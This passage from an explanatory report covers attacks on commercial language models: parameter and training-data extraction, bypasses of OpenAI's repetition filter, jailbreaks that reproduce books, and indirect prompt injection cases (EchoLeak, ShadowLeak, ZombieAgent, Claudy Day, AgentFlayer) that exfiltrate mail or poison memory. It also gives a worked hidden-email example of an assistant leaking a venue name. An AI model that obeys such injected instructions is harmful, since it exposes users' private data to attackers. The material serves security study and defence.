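| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. This was the first time anyone had extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model, although Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for them. The width is a rough indication of a model's total size, which OpenAI did not publish. The attack does not work on earlier layers, because they contain steps other than simple multiplication, and a single such step destroys the pattern in the responses.

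### How the companies closed the gap

The web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives a timeline of the research. The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several that were not. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month.

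Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and they took unusual care. They attacked only models they had advance permission to test, and the only commercial ones were OpenAI's. They left the widths of the GPT-3.5 models out of the paper at OpenAI's request. They never ran the full extraction on those models, and they deleted the data from the attacks they did run. A second research group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the first group's view that keeping it secret would not have protected anyone for long.

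Having both log-probabilities and logit bias made the attack about ten times cheaper, so Google and OpenAI restricted requests that combined the two. An attacker with enough money could still use logit bias alone. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its API was not vulnerable. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but take a useful tool away from customers. Another possible defence is to add noise to the model's output scores, which makes them less accurate for everyone.

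A hosted model can also leak information through a side channel, meaning a trace of how the service runs, such as the time it takes to answer. Carlini and colleagues excluded side channels from their attack, but they cite earlier work in which an attacker running a program on the same server as a language model could learn the sizes of all its hidden layers. Side channels can expose customers too. If a service stores its work on one customer's prompt and reuses it for another's, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else has already sent the same text. If the service sends an answer token by token, an eavesdropper who can't decrypt it may still learn something from the size and timing of each packet. A provider can keep each customer's stored work separate and pad the packets to a uniform size, though this slows the service and uses more bandwidth.

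### Copying a model from its ordinary output

Some models, such as embedding models, can be copied through ordinary use of their API. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use these lists to match questions with documents. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere for under $300. They collected the output for about 8.7 million short texts and search queries, at an estimated cost of $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They then trained BERT, a freely available language model, to produce the same numbers.

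The copies did worse than the originals on tasks less similar to their training data. On two search tests close to that data, the better copy of Cohere's model scored 71.8 out of 100 and the original 71.1. On 17 other search tasks, the original averaged 52.8 and the copy 47.1, while OpenAI's model averaged 52.5 and its copy 46.7. The gap was wider on one task, finding evidence to check factual claims, where Cohere's model scored 89.0 and the copy 70.7. The claim in the paper's abstract that such copies are as effective as the commercial models is therefore overstated.

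A competitor may not need to copy a commercial model. Tamber and colleagues cite another team that started from the same BERT model, trained it in the normal way, and reached a score comparable with OpenAI's and Cohere's on a standard benchmark. The companies can disable little to prevent copying, because the lists of numbers a copier needs are what customers pay for. They can limit or monitor unusually large purchases, but submitting 8.7 million short texts would not be unusual for a company that wants to make its archive searchable.

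### Passages memorised by ChatGPT

Training can also store exact passages of text in a model's parameters. In July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, while working on another paper, noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word several times. At the end of the month he and his colleagues found that some of the output matched text in a public training dataset. Other people posted about the same behaviour in early August without realising where the text came from.

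In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT to continue random snippets of web text, a method that had worked on open models. Only 0.02% of its output was copied from known sources, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chatbot training, so ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then gave it a repetitive task that eventually made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce miscellaneous text. It emitted training data about 150 times as often as before.

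OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's outputs with nine terabytes of web text from four public datasets. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, matched exactly. When they compared recent news articles with older text, they found no coincidental match longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. Their count is probably too low, because they found 150 of 494 outputs on the web when they searched Google by hand, while the datasets contained only 70 of the 494.

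Researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT's training data for $200, including poems, computer code and a website's terms of service. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, which they said belonged to dozens of people. A later version of the study counted only phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 9.5% of outputs. The researchers also estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte of text with a bigger budget, but this assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same pattern as a much smaller open model's.

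The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published the paper 90 days later, on 28 November. By then OpenAI had begun to block requests to repeat a word forever. ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried the attack for its article *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. In December the chatbot began to warn users that such requests might break OpenAI's rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

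### Ways around the filter

OpenAI's filter checked for prompts that repeated a single token. Nasr and colleagues had reported that multi-token words never triggered the attack, but security engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found that some did. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how repeated two-token strings got past the filter and caused GPT-3.5 to output the documentation of a programming tool. GPT-4, which the earlier attack had not affected, output a passage from Genesis. Both texts are public, but the outputs showed that the models could still be made to reproduce memorised material.

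Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024, and within five days its engineers saw that OpenAI had extended the filter. OpenAI confirmed that the findings were vulnerabilities. It had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but let it publish early, on 19 March. OpenAI also added a time limit for very long requests, although it did not accept Dropbox's report about them as a bug.

Meanwhile, several members of the original team had found a more general route. OpenAI sells fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains the model further on them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples, at a cost of $3, to teach GPT-3.5 to continue a text instead of answering as a chatbot. Given short random snippets, the altered model produced memorised text in 23.7% of its outputs,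 compared with 0.3% before. For GPT-4 the figure rose from about 1% to 20.5%. The researchers checked that the recovered passages were not among the fine-tuning examples, to rule out the model repeating what it had just been taught.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. Given the opening of excerpts from published books, the altered GPT-3.5 supplied the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4% of cases. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reconstructed parts of several New York Times articles. The researchers thought this attack would be harder for OpenAI to stop without major changes to its fine-tuning service. How much an attack extracts depends heavily on the model. When the researchers spent $113 trying the repetitive task on Google's newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, they recovered text from only 23 documents.

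### Whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire books from four hosted models. They supplied a book's opening words, asked the model to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that sends many slightly altered versions of a request until the model complies.

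In the best run for each model, Ahmed and colleagues got Claude to reproduce 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, Gemini 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter, and took 5,179 altered requests compared with 258 for Claude. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They also selected books that an open model was already known to have memorised, but most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text, although Claude reproduced nearly all of two books.

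These results may matter in court. In two American copyright cases, judges found that training a model on books can be fair use, and both noted that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court has ruled that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy, though that ruling was under appeal when the paper appeared. The jailbreak complicates the fair use question in American cases, because courts may care whether an ordinary user could get the text or only a determined attacker could.

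The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though the researchers don't connect this with their report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, they published even though the method still worked on some of the systems.

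Fine-tuning also appears to make models reproduce books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) trained models to expand plot summaries into full text. After training on some of an author's books, a model could reproduce up to 60% of others by the same author. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels also made models reproduce books by more than 30 unrelated authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) agrees that fine-tuning can expose memorised text and considers it plausible that leading models could reveal huge amounts this way. It notes that earlier work, including the experiments with New York Times articles, had already established the effect.

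### Why memorised text is harder to protect

When Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs, they removed a cheap way to extract the last layers of their models but left the layers themselves unchanged. Few customers need log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request, so the change caused little disruption. Memorised text is also stored in the parameters, but the model reveals it in its ordinary written answers, which a company can't remove from the API without losing the product.

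The researchers' account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word was an exploit, which a simple filter could block. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised text and that unusual prompts could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. Dropbox's longer strings, the fine-tuning attack and the requests for books all extracted memorised text in other ways. Blocking exploits still has some value, because GPT-4.1's refusals made the Harry Potter attack much more laborious and limited it to one chapter.

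A lasting fix would have to remove the text from the model or keep the model from memorising it. Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, so developers try to delete duplicates. Nasr and colleagues found that this helped only slightly in the open models they tested, perhaps because the deletion was too coarse. The team extracted nearly a gigabyte of text from an open model with six billion parameters, and estimated that verbatim copies took up about a tenth of its capacity. A developer that discovers the problem after release can train a replacement, at great expense, or add more filters.

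Companies can also miss memorised training data when they test only the finished chatbot. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, while a related model without the chatbot training did so 75% of the time. They recommend testing the base model, the version before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. OpenAI had not released the base model behind ChatGPT, so outside researchers could not run that test.

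## Hijacking assistants that read mail, files and web pages

An assistant with access to someone's email can leak messages that were never in its training data, including one that arrived this morning. Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can all search a user's mail or files. An attacker doesn't need an account with any of these companies to get that information. In several attacks published since 2025, the attacker only had to send the victim an email or a calendar invitation.

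These attacks use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. Greshake and colleagues described the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one experiment, they put an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. A search assistant built on GPT-4 read the article and, as instructed, ran a second search, which returned the rest of the attack. They also hid an instruction in a picture and got a model that accepts images to follow it.

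### From an email to a leak

Suppose Priya is planning a surprise party for her colleague Tom, and Tom wants to know where it will be.

1. Tom sends Priya an email about parking. Below his signature, in white letters on a white background, he adds a request to any AI assistant that reads the message. It asks the assistant to find the party's venue and to include in its answer a picture from Tom's website, with the venue's name at the end of the picture's address.
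2. Nothing happens until Priya asks her assistant to summarise the week's messages. The assistant's software collects them and pastes them, with her question, into one long text for the model.
3. The model has no reliable way to tell Priya's request from Tom's, so it may carry out both. It finds the venue, Riverside Hall, in an email from the caterer.
4. The answer contains a good summary and a picture whose address ends in "riverside-hall". Priya's browser automatically asks Tom's website for the picture.
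5. Tom's website logs every address that a visitor requests, as most websites do. He opens the log and reads the name of the venue, while Priya sees at most a broken image.

Tom's trick works only because the assistant can read Priya's private mail, read text written by other people, and send a request to an outside website. In comments to Hackread, Andrew Bolster of the security firm Black Duck called this combination by a common name, the "lethal trifecta". It is hard to avoid because an assistant has to read other people's words to summarise an inbox, and has to reach the web to look things up.

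### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early attack on it that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The data reached the attacker only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

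EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, removed the need for the user to click anything. The security firm Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed how the attack got past three safeguards. One was a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, but it let Aim's email through because the email read like a business request to a human colleague. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one link format. Aim used that format for a picture, which the browser would try to load automatically.

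The last safeguard let the browser load pictures only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request. The browser contacted Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

Microsoft fixed this on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11 June. Aim called the attack "zero-click", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the victim still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the attacker's email. People who ask Copilot about their mail every day could easily do this.

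Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, according to a copy of the CVE record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the same flaw 7.5.

In 2026 the data security firm Varonis published three more attacks on Copilot, all of which began with a link instead of an email. Some links open Copilot with a question already filled in, and an attacker can write that question. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how one click on a genuine Microsoft link let an attacker take data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Microsoft patched the flaw in January, according to TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Injection through a link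 is hard to defend against because the attacker's text arrives as though the user had typed it, so a safeguard that checks only emails and documents would not examine it.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used the same opening against the business version. The link contained an instruction for Copilot to search the victim's email and put a message's subject line, which sometimes contains a login code, into the address of a picture. Microsoft's software neutralised pictures in Copilot's answers only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the picture before the safeguard ran. Microsoft's approved list of picture sources again included a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, this time the search engine Bing.

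Varonis reported the third attack, CoSnitch, to Microsoft in December 2025. Its researchers had asked Copilot Personal whether a link could run a question without the user pressing Enter. Copilot's answer was no, but its explanation included the name of an undocumented setting that Microsoft was supposed to have disabled and that still worked. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link using this setting could make Copilot search a connected Gmail account and send the results to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers also hid instructions in a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, it saved the instructions to its long-term memory, and they applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted them.

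Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026, eight months after the report. Its advisory credits the Varonis researcher and two other people, one of them a Microsoft employee, which suggests that the flaw wasn't especially hard to find.

Microsoft rated both SearchLeak and CoSnitch "critical" on its own scale, but its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, while CoSnitch received 8.8. Both attacks need one click from the victim and no special access. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft counted it as a serious threat to the integrity and availability of data as well as its secrecy. CVSS scores don't reflect whose data is at risk, so an attack on a company's mail and files can score lower than one on a consumer product. The NVD gave SearchLeak a higher score than Microsoft did, 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft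 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### ChatGPT

For most of 2023, ChatGPT would display a picture from any website, and Tom used this weakness. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, describes the fix OpenAI introduced that December. The page that displays ChatGPT's answers began to check whether each outside picture was safe before loading it.

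Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025, gave attackers another way to extract data. It works on its own for up to half an hour, reading web pages and, if the user allows it, Gmail. It opens pages from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, and the security firm Radware found no comparable check there. In Radware's attack, named ShadowLeak, an email about a company restructuring led Deep Research to look up an employee's name and address in another message and send them to Radware's server as part of a URL. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own computers and network would not have seen the leak. Earlier demonstrations, including EchoLeak and Zenity's AgentFlayer, had leaked data through content displayed on the user's own screen.

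Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes several failed versions of the attack, in which the agent recognised the request as malicious and refused. The version that worked resembled a phishing email to an employee, with claims of authority, a deadline and assurances that the website was safe. Radware reports that it succeeded in 100% of repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of an email with the same wording and says that it worked 50% of the time. Radware had several variants, so the two companies may have tested different ones. Even at a 50% success rate, an attacker who sent three emails would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, assuming each attempt was independent.

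Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only if it left the address unchanged, so it could no longer add stolen data to the end of one.

In September, Zvika Babo of Radware reported an attack, which the firm called ZombieAgent, that got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a separate web address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. This complied with the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address.

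Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar gap in the rules on memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT remember facts about a user between conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had read from a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then read from the service. If a user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT, the file could add instructions to ChatGPT's memory to read the latest email from the attacker before answering any question. In another version, ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same attack to each address.

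Bugcrowd, which handles flaw reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

### Gemini and Claude

An attacker may not need to get any data out, and controls on web addresses would not stop an attack that turns on a boiler. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini that used Google Calendar invitations containing hidden instructions, which Gemini read when the user made a routine request. The reported results include leaking the user's emails, deleting calendar events, starting a Zoom video stream from the user's device, and opening the windows and turning on the boiler in the user's home. Conference Intel's *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents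 with a Simple Google Calendar Invite*, a summary of the researchers' talk at the Black Hat security conference, counts 14 attacks and says that Google deployed mitigations after a private report.

Anthropic's Claude had a weakness much like Copilot's. A link can open Claude with a question already in the box, and Luz (2026) found in *Claudy Day* that the link could also carry text the box didn't show. Claude read the hidden text when the user pressed Enter. Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, used it to make Claude search the user's past conversations and save anything sensitive to a file. Claude runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that can't reach most of the internet. But the sandbox could reach Anthropic's API, so Claude could upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account.

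To get people to open the link, an attacker could buy a Google ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but led to the malicious prompt. This was possible because Anthropic's website forwarded visitors to any address specified in a link. The whole attack worked on an ordinary account with no connected services.

Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis Security published its report in March 2026. Oasis's page, last updated in May, still describes the upload route and the forwarding flaw as "currently being addressed". A later Oasis report described an attack on Claude Desktop, the version people install on their own computers, that used the same upload route and then ran code.

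### Demonstrations and criminal use

| Attack and product | Published | Finder | What the attack did | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Aim Security | Leaked company data after an email, without a click | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | May 2025 |
| Calendar invitations, Google Gemini | August 2025 | Nassi and colleagues | Leaked email, deleted events, controlled home devices | — | Mitigations by August 2025 |
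| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | September 2025 | Radware | Leaked Gmail data from OpenAI's servers | — | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | January 2026 | Radware | Got around the ShadowLeak fix and persisted in memory | — | 16 December 2025 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | January 2026 | Varonis | Leaked personal data after one click | — | January 2026 |
| Claudy Day, Claude.ai | March 2026 | Oasis Security | Leaked past conversations through a pre-filled link | — | Hidden text fixed; Oasis listed two other flaws as unresolved in May 2026 |
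| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Varonis | Leaked company email after one click | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | August 2026 | Varonis and two others | Leaked connected Gmail data; altered memory | 8.8 (Microsoft) | 18 August 2026 |

Researchers carried out all eight attacks, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them first. Microsoft's advisories mark SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and SC Media reported that the company had said the same of EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that ShadowLeak isn't evidence of a campaign against real victims. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of weaponising prompt injection to take data from a commercial product, but EchoLeak was a test. The 2024 attack on Copilot was an earlier, similar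 test that differed mainly in needing a click.

Victims would have trouble noticing such an attack. EchoLeak's email asked Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the customer's network. The AI company is therefore best placed to find past abuse in its records, but it also has the most reason to hope there was none. OpenAI writes that "real-world" prompt injection is becoming more like social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security rules. The detailed example in its post is an email from outside researchers, so it doesn't show whether criminals have adopted the method.

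Attackers may not need prompt injection yet, because ordinary phishing still works on people. But prompt injection takes much less skill than gradient attacks on classifiers. It needs only a well-written email, and once one person finds wording that works, anyone can copy it.

### Why the fixes keep failing

Microsoft's and OpenAI's fixes left the underlying weakness in place, because the model still can't reliably distinguish instructions from the text it reads. The quick fix is to block the route by which the data left. Microsoft stopped EchoLeak in May 2025, but a year later SearchLeak used Bing much as EchoLeak had used Teams. Varonis recommends checking whether each service on an approved list can fetch outside addresses. Microsoft could have done this after EchoLeak, since the general problem was public by then.

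New features also add new ways for data to leak. The 2023 check on pictures did not cover an agent that opens pages from OpenAI's servers. Check Point Research later found that data could leave ChatGPT through its code-execution environment, and Tenable found several flaws that exposed users' memories and chat history, including one that bypassed a safety feature. In Claude, data could leave through a file-upload service that Anthropic provides for legitimate uses.

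As ZombieAgent illustrates, an attacker can learn something from any choice the assistant makes that is visible from outside. With 37 addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, each request reveals about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). Cutting the list to two addresses would only slow the attack down. Each request would still reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 20 answers are enough to identify any six-digit login code, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A rule about what an address may contain therefore can't stop the leak completely. The company also has to limit how many outside requests the assistant makes after it has read something private, or keep the attacker from seeing them.

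*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, suggests that the assistant should not visit the same address twice in a session. Rehberger accepts that a small amount of data could still get out. He also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's protections and may build a new feature without them.

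### Training and filters compared with hard limits

Companies can try to keep the assistant from being fooled, or limit what it can do if it is. The first approach includes training the model to refuse, filtering incoming text for suspicious instructions, and marking outside text as untrusted. These defences are soft because they depend on a model judging correctly each time. The second approach can use hard limits, which are rules in ordinary software that apply regardless of the model's output.

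Soft defences barely inconvenience users and stop many attacks. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT leak secrets fail because the model's training leads it to refuse, though it gives no figure. Radware's early attempts also failed, which supports this. However, OpenAI says filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. An average success rate can also mislead. Radware rewrote its email until it worked, and an attacker could do the same on a private account before sending the final version to thousands of people.

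Some defences are weaker than they sound. Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping outside emails in tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside those tags. They call this a hard separation, but it works only if the model follows that rule. The NCSC's objection to marking text as data applies here too.

OpenAI now argues for designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to detect every lie.

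OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes such a limit for web addresses. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, crawls the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if that exact address is on the record. Otherwise it must look for another source or show the user a warning. The address that ended in "riverside-hall" would fail this test because it didn't exist until the assistant wrote it. In March OpenAI described a related check, which looks for information from the conversation in anything ChatGPT is about to send to an outsider. The check either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

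This rule is much better than the one ZombieAgent defeated, because the attacker's choice of wording matters far less. It also makes ChatGPT less useful, because the assistant has to ask before opening the many legitimate addresses that aren't public, such as a link to a shared document or a booking confirmation. OpenAI had considered allowing only well-known websites but decided that this wouldn't be enough on its own. Some trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Anthropic's did, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The same could happen with OpenAI's own warnings, and OpenAI didn't report in its post how often they appear.

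Other hard limits make the assistant less useful in more noticeable ways. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from turning addresses into clickable links, so users have to copy them by hand. Microsoft reportedly gave customers ways to keep outside emails out of Copilot's answers. That removes the attacker's text, but a salesperson who asks Copilot what a customer wants may get an answer that ignores the customer's emails. Radware and Varonis instead sell software that monitors the assistant for behaviour that doesn't match the user's request. This leaves the assistant's abilities intact, but the person or software judging the mismatch can make mistakes too.

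How much a limit inconveniences users depends on the task. Asking for confirmation before Gemini opens a window takes a few seconds and would hardly bother anyone. Deep Research is meant to work alone for half an hour, so asking before every page it reads would defeat its purpose. A company could instead let the agent freely read either the web or the user's mail, but not both. Many research tasks need only one of them, though a user who wants a report that combines the two would have to do part of the work by hand.

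Limits on outgoing data also don't stop attacks that do harm through what the assistant tells its user, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything. In one of Varonis's CoSnitch tests, altered memory led Copilot to tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Radware changed the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

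## How a finding is made public

Radware reported ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent to OpenAI and waited for the fixes before publishing, giving each attack a memorable name. Many findings about commercial AI become public in much the same way. A researcher picks a well-known product, reports a flaw privately and keeps quiet while the company works on it. The researcher then names the finding, publishes a written report and often gives a conference talk with videos, and the press covers it. Each step helps people notice or check the finding, but can also make it look bigger or simpler than it is.

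### AgentFlayer at Black Hat

The security firm Zenity went through all these steps in August 2025 with a set of prompt injection attacks it called AgentFlayer. Its co-founder Michael Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented them at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Bargury listed the results in a newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, and some of the companies later gave statements to the press.

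| Product | What Zenity demonstrated | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Found secret keys in the user's files and sent them out; planted false memories | Blocked the injection and paid $1,111 |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Made a customer service agent hand over its customer database | Blocked the injection and paid $8,000 |
| Cursor with Jira | Used a support ticket to steal a programmer's passwords and keys | Called it a known issue and closed the report |
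| Salesforce Einstein | Changed customers' email addresses so that messages went through the attacker | Closed the report; said it had fixed the flaw on 11 July |
| Google Gemini | Gave the user the attacker's bank details | Closed the report; later said new defences fixed this type of issue |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Showed the user a phishing link | Closed the report |

Thousands of companies use the products Zenity tested, so their security staff could quickly see whether the talk concerned them. For Copilot Studio, Zenity chose an example Microsoft had used to promote the product, in which the customer was the consultancy McKinsey. But a list of famous targets can mislead people choosing between products, because prompt injection threatens any assistant that reads outsiders' text, and a rival Zenity didn't test may be no safer.

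Private reporting gave the companies time to act and produced some independent confirmation. OpenAI and Microsoft paid for the reports, which they had little reason to do if the attacks didn't work. The status of the other reports was less clear. Zenity (2025) wrote in its press release that several companies had declined to fix the flaws and had called them intended functionality. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* at first relayed Zenity's account that every company except OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio team had answered "won't fix". But Salesforce had told Zenity that its engineers were working on the problem, and it later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the problem almost four weeks before the talk. Salesforce had closed Zenity's report without giving a date, so Zenity may not have known about the fix.

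Presenting a flaw at a conference adds a deadline to the embargo, set by the event's schedule rather than by the flaw. Zenity previewed AgentFlayer to some people the week before Black Hat and promised to release the full technical details after the talk. Anyone writing about it on the day of the talk therefore had Zenity's conclusions before the evidence needed to check them.

The shared name made six reports easy to remember and search for, but it also obscured their differences. Zenity's press release called all six "0click" attacks. Bargury's newsletter classes the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as one-click, because the assistant has to persuade the user to make a mistake, such as following a phishing link. But the abstract for the Black Hat talk *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025) had promised "no phishing, no social engineering". Even the ChatGPT attack, like EchoLeak, began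 only when the victim asked the assistant to work with the attacker's material.

On stage, Bargury was "a great showman and natural comedian", according to SC Media, whose reporter couldn't type fast enough to get all the details. A video of ChatGPT searching someone's files on a stranger's behalf is more convincing than a written description, but it shows only one success, so the audience can't tell how often the attack works. Neither the newsletter nor the press release gives a success rate. Such rates can be contentious. Radware and OpenAI, for example, gave different figures for ShadowLeak.

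Press coverage of the ChatGPT attack varied. The Decoder pointed out that the attack could send out only small amounts of data, not whole documents. Ynet's *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) called it a global first that allowed "full account takeover". Bargury had claimed control over the victim's ChatGPT conversations and, through them, access to Google Drive. This is serious, but it doesn't give the attacker the victim's password.

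Incident databases then draw on press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an AI-generated entry, classed Zenity's demonstration as an incident in which someone had exploited ChatGPT "to cause harm". Zenity returned to Black Hat in 2026 with attacks on AI browsers from five companies, and OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) again described significant harm to users. A researcher who used these entries to count real attacks would be counting conference demonstrations.

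### Four findings in ten days

Journalists can also combine separate results into a finding that none of the researchers made. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* presented four recent publications as examples of the same flaw.

Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, accepted fake clicks. Another browser extension could forge a click to start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's mail, documents or calendar. The Next Web wrote that any extension could do this. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the software and confirmed the flaw, but reported that the hostile extension needs permission to run code on Anthropic's website and that, by default, the user still has to approve the task.

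In another of the four studies, researchers emailed instructions to an AI agent, and it saved them to its long-term memory more than half the time. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security firm Semgrep corrupted an open model with ten training examples, for under £75, so that it wrote insecure code. The security firm PromptArmor studied connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Slack. It counted how often they changed and did not break into anything.

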